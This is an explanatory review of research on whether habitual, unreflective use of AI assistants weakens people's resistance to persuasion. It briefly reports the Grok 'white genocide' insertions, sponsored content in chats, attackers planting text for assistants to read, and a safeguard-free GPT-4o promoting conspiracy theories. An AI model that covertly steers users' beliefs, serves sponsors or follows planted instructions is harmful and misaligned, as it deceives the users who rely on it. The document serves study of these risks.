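# Does habitual, unreflective use of AI assistants make people easier to persuade?

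## What does it mean to say that AI use weakens resistance to persuasion?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and many now ask an assistant before they use a search engine, ask a colleague or try to remember the answer themselves. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether this habit makes people easier to persuade, whether by the assistant, by people who can shape its answers, or by anyone else.

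Ruth, an imaginary user who manages a dental practice, asks her assistant about forty questions on an ordinary day: how to word an awkward email, whether a rash needs a doctor, which dishwasher to buy, what a local ballot measure would do to her taxes. She glances at most of the answers and acts on them, and usually this serves her well. But the answer about the rash might be wrong, the dishwasher's maker might have paid for its place in the reply, and the company that runs the assistant might have tuned it to favour one side of the ballot measure. In a cruder case, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites that episode to illustrate a common fear, that providers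 could steer what millions of users believe. Ruth might also be readier than she was two years ago to believe a man who phones that evening posing as her bank, even though he has nothing to do with the assistant.

### Persuasion, manipulation and resistance

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes both a doctor explaining a test result and a fraudster lying to a victim. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) had already drawn this contrast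 for AI systems. The 2026 paper also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If someone uses a sponsored answer to exploit Ruth's haste and sell her a dishwasher that turns out fine, they have wronged her even though she has lost nothing.

What counts as manipulation is disputed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reason. Believing what someone tells you, on the other hand, involves no conscious reasoning and is hardly ever manipulation. So Ruth's accepting an answer without thought does not show that anyone has manipulated her, though it may make her easier to manipulate. A manipulator can also encourage reliance deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes among its examples of tactics making a person doubt her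 own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

Resistance needs a narrower meaning here than it often has. The kind worth keeping is the ability and readiness to notice, question and reject an attempt at influence that does not deserve to succeed. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) distinguish actively trying to keep one's attitude from merely failing to change it. People who make that effort may counterargue (produce objections, silently or aloud), doubt the source, or watch for the persuader's tricks. They may also decide that the evidence does not apply to them, as some smokers do with cancer statistics, so a person can resist a great deal and still judge badly.

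### Frequent use and unreflective use

Reflexive use means consulting an assistant and accepting its output quickly, with little thought about either step. Habitual use has become automatic through repetition, so a familiar situation triggers it without a fresh decision. Use can be habitual without being fully reflexive. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits*, a study of exercise trainers, distinguishes a habit of starting an activity from a habit in carrying it out. Similarly, someone might open the assistant automatically whenever a question occurs to them and then read the answer with care. Frequent use isn't necessarily habitual either. *Creatures of habit* notes, in a discussion of clinicians' behaviour, that people can do a thing often without doing it automatically.

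Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, describe reflective use, the opposite of reflexive use, based on interviews with three experts and a discussion among four more. A reflective user asks beforehand whether the task suits an AI, engages with the content of the answer while reading it, and considers afterwards what to do differently next time. Someone could do all this forty times a day, so frequent use can still be reflective. Similarly, under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, neither extensive use nor a conversation of a hundred messages counts by itself as a sign of dependency.

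Some evidence suggests that heavy users of AI check its output more than light users do. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, wrote a 13-item questionnaire on whether people verify AI output, try to understand how the systems work and reflect on relying on them. Among 290 American users, those who used AI more often scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.26 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.23 for verification but close to zero, at 0.08, for reflection. A weakness is that people described their own behavior, although their scores were unrelated to a standard measure of wanting to look good. With a correlation of this size, many heavy users could also still check nothing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that people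 who interact with AI often are just as likely as other people to be deceived by it.

Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance concerns how people evaluate answers, not how many they ask for, a point that *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) makes about software engineers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) finds the same threshold, acceptance of wrong output, across research on AI-assisted decisions. Lau and colleagues instead define overreliance as depending on AI more than its accuracy warrants, and the two definitions can give different results. If Ruth's assistant is right 95 times in 100 and she accepts all 100 answers, she has overrelied five times under the first definition, but her general policy may still suit the assistant's record rather well.

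Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external aid, such as a calculator, a note or an AI assistant. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, use the standard definition from the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, which is broad enough to include counting on one's fingers. Reminders, one form of offloading, can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reserve the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Ruth offloads when she has the assistant add up invoices, but she surrenders when she asks it whether a supplier is honest and adopts its answer as her own opinion.

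### Three claims, and who could profit from each

The worry about Ruth combines three claims. The first is that people accept more influence while they are using an assistant reflexively (the momentary effect). This is plausible largely because of dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. The second is that repeated use makes people trust an assistant more than its record warrants, so that it persuades them more easily (the trust effect). The obvious precedent is automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems less closely because the systems have usually worked well. The third is that relying on an assistant makes people worse at judging other sources, even when the assistant is absent (the carry-over effect).

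Any of these effects could occur without the other two. Only the momentary effect is present if Ruth accepts a false claim about the ballot measure because she is reading in a hurry, but trusts the assistant no more than it deserves and reads her newspaper as critically as ever. Only the trust effect is present if reading slowly would not change what she accepts, but a year of good recipes and emails has led her to trust the assistant about pensions, where it is often wrong. Only the carry-over effect is present if she thinks the assistant is mediocre and discounts its answers, but has handed it so much of her comparing and summarising that she no longer notices the flaw in a campaign leaflet's argument.

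The difference matters for third parties because only some of them reach Ruth through the assistant. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats, and an attacker can alter an assistant's answers by planting text for it to read. The momentary effect and the trust effect both help these companies and attackers, because their message appears to come from the assistant. Third parties who reach Ruth by phone, email or poster gain only if the carry-over effect is real. The man posing as her bank cannot use her trust in the assistant, and that trust may even work against him if she asks the assistant about his call before sending any money.

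### Why quick acceptance is often sensible

Relying on a shortcut is rational when it tends to lead to the right answer, and no one has time to verify forty answers a day. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, access to it improves accuracy on average when 25*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 0.375. This holds only if people keep following the chatbot at the same rate, but an assistant would have to be very poor to fall below that threshold.

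The sum also depends on errors being random and equally harmful, but a persuader's errors are not. An assistant that is right 99 times in 100, but wrong whenever a sponsor's product comes up, has an excellent record and is still an effective way for the sponsor to persuade users.

Being influenced is not harmful in itself. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which three exchanges with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the participants who resisted were not showing better judgment. People need to be able to tell good influence from bad, which can be measured roughly as how far true messages move a person's beliefs minus how far false ones do. Suppose true messages move Ruth 10 points on a 100-point scale of belief and false ones move her 4, a gap of 6. If a year of using the assistant adds 5 points to both figures, she has become easier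 to persuade but the gap is unchanged, and whether she is worse off depends on how many of the messages she meets are false. If true messages still move her 10 points but false ones now move her 9, the gap has shrunk to 1, and she has lost most of her ability to resist false messages while accepting true ones.

### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign several thousand people to three groups for, say, six months. Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to rely on an assistant may have been less critical to begin with. One group would use an assistant reflexively, through a screen that shows only an answer and a button to accept it. Another would use the same assistant reflectively, writing down their own answer first and checking a source afterwards. The third would use no assistant. At the start and end of the study, everyone would rate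 a set of beliefs, receive true and false messages about them, and rate the beliefs again. The messages would come from the familiar assistant, an unfamiliar one, and sources without AI, such as a leaflet or a caller.

Each claim can be tested with a different comparison. The momentary effect would appear on the first day, before trust or skill had time to change, if unreflective users accepted true and false messages at more similar rates than reflective users did. The trust effect would appear if users accepted more false messages from the familiar assistant over time, but not from an unfamiliar source that was equally accurate. The carry-over effect would appear if, with the assistant switched off, unreflective users were more often fooled by the leaflet and the caller than people who had gone without the assistant.

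Researchers have developed most of the components needed to test whether AI use weakens resistance to persuasion, but in separate studies. Persuasion experiments typically measure belief. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people rate a position from 0 to 100, discuss it for at least five turns with a model that argued one side (a control group read information cards instead), and rate it again. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses a similar design. But these experiments last one session, and participants bring their existing habits, so the results show how persuasive a chatbot is, not how months of use have affected people. Shaw and Nave deliberately mixed right and wrong answers, but used puzzles instead of contested claims. The trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) removed the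 assistant, but after only 10 to 15 minutes of help, and they measured task performance instead of resistance to persuasion.

Longer trials are scarcer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to none, and the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks. The study therefore had a no-use group, but it concerned advice and human company. The closest longer trial on persuasion is by Velez and colleagues. Their 3,160 participants spent four weeks getting used to an assistant, and for the next eight weeks the assistant quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. But all the participants used an assistant, reflexive use was not randomly assigned, and the arguments came only from AI. The study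 can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about persuasion by a familiar assistant, but none about the carry-over effect.

Surveys can cover years of natural use, but they cannot separate cause from effect. Their results also differ in direction. The correlation in Lau and colleagues' data is positive, but Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. Conversation logs show what people do of their own accord, but rarely what they believed afterwards.

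### How to read the sizes of effects

Most results are given in standard deviations or percentage points, and Velez and colleagues report both. At the end of their experiment, some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers vary in a group, was roughly 1.4 points, so the shift comes to 0.36 SD. The conversation also shifted the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot had argued. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.05 points, or 0.034 SD, and the vote by 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

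SDs make it possible to compare studies that use different scales. Percentage points are easier to picture, but their size depends on how many people started near the dividing line. In many persuasion experiments, they instead measure average movement along a scale from 0 to 100, which can happen without anyone changing sides. The two units can also rank results in opposite orders. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies* (Agrawal, Sutar and Singh, 2026) describes a trial in which students who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a memory test 45 days later, against 68.5% for students who had learned in the traditional way. That 11-point difference is about half the 21 points in the voting example, but it equals 0.68 SD, nearly double the 0.36 in that example, because the students' scores were close together.

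## Does thinking less make people easier to persuade?

The momentary effect depends on the assumption that people are easier to persuade when they think little about a message. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s and found that it holds for weak messages, but that thinking less makes strong messages less persuasive. Two models of persuasion explain why.

### Two models of persuasion

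In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking about the merits of a message by weighing its arguments, comparing them with what one already knows, and producing objections or further support. People do this when they are both willing and able. They are more likely to be willing if the outcome affects them, and they need time, attention and some knowledge to do it. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* gives the example of a person running to work, who will hardly scrutinise what a canvasser says about a soda tax. Listeners who do think a message through move towards it if their thoughts are mostly favourable, and may move away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route, and they expect the resulting attitudes to last.

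A listener who lacks the will or the ability to think through an argument takes the peripheral route and decides whether to agree based on a cue, such as the speaker's white coat or pleasant manner. Cues can also change opinions, but the change usually doesn't last as long as one that comes from careful thought. If the listener finds no useful cue, the original attitude stays the same. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most cases fall between them.

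Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar. Systematic processing takes effort, so people do it only when they are able and motivated (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). Heuristic processing applies a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice, such as the speaker's credentials. Chaiken's model adds that people stop thinking once they are as confident as they want to be. If Ruth is content to be 60% sure about a dishwasher, the rule "the assistant is usually right" may be enough. If she wants to be 95% sure about a rash, the same rule doesn't make her confident enough, so she reads the reasons. Both kinds of processing can also happen at once. For example, a speaker's credentials can affect how a listener interprets an ambiguous argument.

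Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable communicator who gave either two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to care. Six arguments changed these students' opinions more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more by the likable communicator, however many arguments the message contained.

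### What distraction does

In an early experiment by Festinger and Maccoby (1964), members of student fraternities heard a speech attacking fraternities, and those who watched an unrelated film at the same time tended to change their minds more. It looked as though distraction helped persuaders by keeping listeners from counterarguing. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, suspected that this depended on how good the arguments were. They played students a message about tuition fees while the students recorded where the letter X flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes left less attention for the message. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion* summarises the version in which the message proposed a cut in fees, and the pattern makes a two-by-two table:

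| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild distraction** | Students agreed with the cut | Students disagreed with the cut |
| **Heavy distraction** | Agreement was lower than with mild distraction | Agreement was higher than with mild distraction |

Students who weren't distracted noticed the flaws in the weak arguments and the merits of the strong ones. Distraction kept students from noticing either, and those who were heavily distracted agreed about equally with the weak and strong arguments.

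Thinking less can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on how many of the arguments they hear are strong. Suppose strong arguments move an attentive person 10 points on a 100-point scale, weak arguments move the same person 0, and either kind moves a distracted person 5. If a share *q* of the arguments are strong, the attentive person moves 10*q* points on average and the distracted person moves 5. Distraction therefore increases persuasion only when *q* is below one half. At exactly one half, both people move the same amount on average, but the distracted person no longer distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones. An experiment that measured only average movement would not detect that loss.

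However, researchers in this tradition usually test their arguments beforehand and call an argument strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts, so a well-constructed falsehood can count as strong. Paying attention protects people when they are able to see an argument's flaws, but it can make them more vulnerable when they can't.

### Belief and suspicion in busy people

Distraction can also make people remember false claims as true. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, taught participants invented vocabulary with sentences such as "a monishna is a star". Most sentences were followed by the word "true" or "false", and sometimes then by a tone that signaled participants to press a button. This interruption hardly affected memory for true sentences, which participants identified correctly 58% of the time with it and 55% without it. For false sentences, accuracy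 fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that participants misremembered as true rose from 21% to 33%. Gilbert proposes that people accept a claim as they understand it and reject it only in a further step, which an interruption can prevent.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) found a similar pattern in judgements with more at stake. Participants read crime reports in which red text marked the false statements, and then recommended prison terms. Some participants saw false statements that made the crime look worse, and others saw ones that made it look milder. Participants who could concentrate recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime look worse and six when they made it look milder. Those who also had to search for digits on the screen recommended about eleven years and six.

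But people have no prior knowledge about monishnas, whereas Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used claims that participants could check against what they already knew, and found that they rejected false ones quickly and with little effort. Haste should therefore be most dangerous on subjects people know little about, which are often the ones they ask an assistant about.

Thinking also helps people recognise a persuader's motives and tactics. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that people learn about these over a lifetime. Once a customer recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, they see both the compliment and the salesperson differently. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested whether busy people can still use this knowledge. Participants judged salespeople who flattered customers. Some took the role of the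 customer and had to manage the interaction, while others observed and had more attention to spare. When the selfish motive was obvious, both groups noticed it and rated the salesperson lower. When it was less obvious, the busy customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. If that result carries over to assistants, Ruth would still notice an answer that reads like an advertisement when she is in a hurry, but would be more likely to miss a sponsor's influence on which three dishwashers the answer compares.

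Of these experiments, the one in *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) is the closest to everyday reading. In it, 1,635 online workers judged true and false political headlines. They first judged each headline under a time limit while holding a pattern in memory, and then reconsidered it with no time limit. Reconsidering reduced their belief in the false headlines but not in the true ones. It also left the gap between partisans unchanged, which counts against the theory that people use reflection mainly to defend their own side. The experiment supports the momentary effect, since people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they were rushed. A headline contains hardly any argument, though, so the experiment can't show what happens when a fluent adviser answers every doubt.

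### Objections to the two-speed picture

Some psychologists reject the division into two kinds of thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion has a single route. "A cardiologist recommends it" and "it halved deaths in a trial" are both evidence, and a listener uses both by applying a rule that connects the evidence to a conclusion. In the classic experiments, the facts about the speaker were usually short and came first, while the arguments were long, so only motivated people got through the arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the speaker long and demanding, the motivated participants were the ones who used it. On this view, busy people miss whatever is hard to process, whether it is an argument or a credential.

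Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) extend the argument to judgement in general. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, sometimes the same ones, and that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, criticise dual-process theories for treating fast thinking as unintentional, unconscious, effortless and hard to control all at once. Thinking often has some of these properties without the others. For example, a practised driver changes gear on purpose but with hardly any effort.

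The distraction results still hold despite these criticisms, because they require only that attention is limited and that finding flaws takes some of it. But the critics do undermine the further inference that Ruth was not reasoning if she accepted the answer quickly. She may have applied a sound rule about trusting a source with a good record.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, disputes that thinking less makes people easier to persuade. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people by default distrust whatever conflicts with their beliefs, and that accepting something surprising takes more mental work than rejecting it. If so, thinking less should make people more stubborn. Petty and Cacioppo's model allows for this, since a person who neither thinks about a message nor responds to a cue keeps their old attitude. The strong-argument column of the distraction table also fits, because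 distraction kept students from taking in a good case they would otherwise have agreed with.

Mercier's argument is strongest when people already hold a view and have no special reason to trust the speaker. Ruth has opinions about taxes, so she would resist an unwelcome claim about the ballot measure even on a busy day. She has no opinion about dishwashers and asked for the advice herself, so she has little reason to resist it. Bago and colleagues' result is also a problem for a broad version of his claim, because people believed more false headlines when they were rushed.

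### Which route AI persuasion takes

The largest study of the subject suggests that AI models don't persuade people mainly through cues, such as an air of authority, which would work best on inattentive users. The study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants rated a position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that argued for one side. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

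The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Giving the model information about the individual participant added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

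These results are what one would expect if participants were attending to the arguments, and so is their persistence. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. Participants also reported learning more in the conversations that persuaded them more. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that the people whom models persuaded most were higher in need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. They also trusted AI more, so need for cognition may not fully explain why they were more persuaded, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mainly persuade people who think little.

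Conversation seems to persuade people more than a single message does. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. A back-and-forth might hold people's attention or let the model answer their particular objections. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Argyle and colleagues that found little benefit from interaction, although they were much smaller.

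### A flood of facts as a cue

The same numbers could also arise if people followed a simple rule, agreeing with a proposal because it has many arguments behind it, without assessing any of them. Petty and Cacioppo demonstrated this in 1984 by giving students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more with nine arguments than with three, whether the arguments were good or bad. Students who might have to take it agreed more when given nine good arguments, but less when given nine bad ones. But uninvolved students in Chaiken's experiment ignored the number of arguments, so people don't always follow the rule.

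The pace of the AI conversations makes such a shortcut tempting. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Over nine minutes, that is about one every 22 seconds, including the time the participant spent typing. At that rate, even a conscientious reader has to take most claims on trust. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that speed and volume were central to AI's lead over skilled people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human speed and message length.

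Accuracy is a partial test of whether participants could check the facts. If they could, conversations with more errors should have persuaded them less. Yet the fact-heavy instruction made that version of GPT-4o more persuasive while the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In a separate condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told another model, Llama 3.1, to invent information, and it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Participants apparently responded to how much evidence the models offered and were largely unable to tell which of it was sound.

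That pattern fits people who use a shallow rule that more claims make a message more convincing, but it also fits careful readers who follow every argument and can't check its premises. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to hold the number of claims constant, vary their relevance and logic, and distract half of the participants. If people use quantity as a cue, irrelevant facts should persuade distracted participants about as well as relevant ones.

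The two explanations have much the same implications for a user's safety, as an experiment on conspiracy theories illustrates. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief when instructed to promote the theory as it was at lowering belief when instructed to argue against it. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory. They were taking part in a conversation about a subject they had already thought about, but this did not give the truth any advantage.

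### Arguing less with a machine

People might also counterargue less for reasons unrelated to haste. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also moved further towards the opposing view. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

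Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change a machine's, so they argue less with AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back entrenches people's beliefs by making them search for reasons to support them, so those who don't argue stay more open. When experimenters tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could change its mind, or by asking them to try to persuade their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

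Other experiments with the same kind of deception have produced different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a model argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some participants were told the model was an AI and others that it was an expert, whom many took to be human. The label made no difference to how much people changed their minds. It also had no measurable effect on their use of argumentative connecting words, a measure close to Tomaino's.

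In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. The researchers expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when labelled as an AI, but it was less persuasive. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among participants who knew it was an AI, and by nearly 6 points more among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they counterargued. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to explain much of the difference in persuasion.

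The findings may conflict partly because of whom participants thought they were arguing with. Tomaino's participants thought the alternative to an AI was another participant, an equal they might enjoy arguing with about jogging, while Boissin's thought it was an expert, whom few people expect to persuade. The subject probably matters too. Preferences about exercise depend heavily on which reasons come to mind, so failing to rehearse one's own could make a large difference, whereas evidence can contradict the claims in a conspiracy theory. Reason reports that in a study of debates with GPT-4, people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. But those participants were guessing what their opponent was, and losing the argument may have influenced their guess.

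People argue more with an AI when they suspect it of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Americans who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party pushed back more, and ChatGPT changed their minds 28% less than it did without the message. How willing people are to listen to an AI therefore depends on what they think it is for, and can change quickly.

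Listening without arguing is also different from reflexive use. Someone may read an AI's case closely and see no point in replying, while a person in a hurry may neither read it nor argue. Most of Ruth's forty questions involve no debate. In that respect they resemble the one-way message in Tomaino's experiments, which eliminated the AI's advantage. If she discussed the ballot measure with her assistant for ten minutes, she would be thinking harder than she had all day, but her reluctance to argue could matter more.

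## How often do people accept an assistant's answer without checking it?

In single-session experiments, most people who ask an AI assistant for an answer accept it when it is wrong. Researchers need wrong answers to measure checking, because people accept a right answer whether or not they check it. Wrong answers are still an imperfect test, since someone can check one and miss the mistake.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

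Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with hypotheses they registered in advance, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The test suits a study of unreflective acceptance because anyone who adds up the two prices can catch the mistake in seconds. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because many people already know the originals.

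Participants took an online survey that included a ChatGPT window, which they could ignore or use to ask about anything. If they asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory, about a third of whom had no chatbot. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

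The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed what people would have answered. Its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, so many participants would have given it anyway. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only those puzzles, accuracy on them fell by roughly 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in roughly one consultation in four, the chatbot led someone to miss a puzzle they would have solved alone. In most of the other cases where people followed it, they would have made the same mistake without it.

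A chatbot that confirms a person's mistake can still do harm, because it makes the person surer of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 77.0 among participants with the chatbot and 65.3 among those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

### What haste and rewards changed

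The other two experiments come closer to testing the momentary effect, because they varied people's time or motivation to think. In one, about half of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, about half of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its answer. The gap between the last two rates measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

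| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory experiment** | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| **No time limit** | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| **30-second limit** | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| **No reward or feedback** | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| **Reward and feedback** | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Reward and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become distrustful. This supports the momentary effect, since it suggests that people had been accepting answers they could have checked. However, the feedback also showed participants that this chatbot was often wrong. Because the feedback always came with the reward, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from thinking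 harder.

The time limit provides weaker support. The gap disappeared, but the change could have been due to chance, and it arose because hurried people followed fewer right answers rather than more wrong ones. Some may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, time pressure made people about 12 percentage points less likely to catch the chatbot's errors. But most of that drop came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then got the puzzle wrong themselves, so haste seems to have harmed their own reasoning more than it increased their deference.

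Even with reward and feedback, people did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it. Every participant in that experiment attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. Those with reward and feedback got 64.2% of these right, but only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, a shortfall of 18.7 points. The others got 42.4% and 30.7%, a shortfall of 11.7 points. The motivated participants caught more of the chatbot's mistakes, but they had also become better at solving puzzles alone, so they had more to lose by following it. One unaided puzzle per person is too few to show that reward and feedback widened the shortfall, but there is no sign that they narrowed it.

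People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, but the researchers asked about trust only after the puzzles, so the session may have affected what people reported. People high in need for cognition followed wrong answers less often, as did people who scored high on a short intelligence test. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models persuaded people high in need for cognition more than others. A likely reason is that people can catch a wrong price for the ball by thinking for a minute, but can't tell which facts in a political argument are false just by thinking hard about it.

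### Does AI add a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave explain their results by extending dual-process theory, which divides thinking into the fast and slow kinds that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2. They add System 3, reasoning by software outside the person's head. In their account, people who surrender have at most a brief intuition of their own before they adopt the AI's output. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which a person passes a question to the AI and gets an answer back without thinking about either.

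The argument for a new system is that AI combines properties that used to be separate. Nave points out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that a chatbot's answers look analytical, like System 2's, but take almost no effort to get. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) contrasts AI with a human expert, who knows one field, is only sometimes available, and shows signs of doubt that prompt the listener to weigh the advice. A chatbot will answer on nearly any subject at any hour and rarely sounds unsure.

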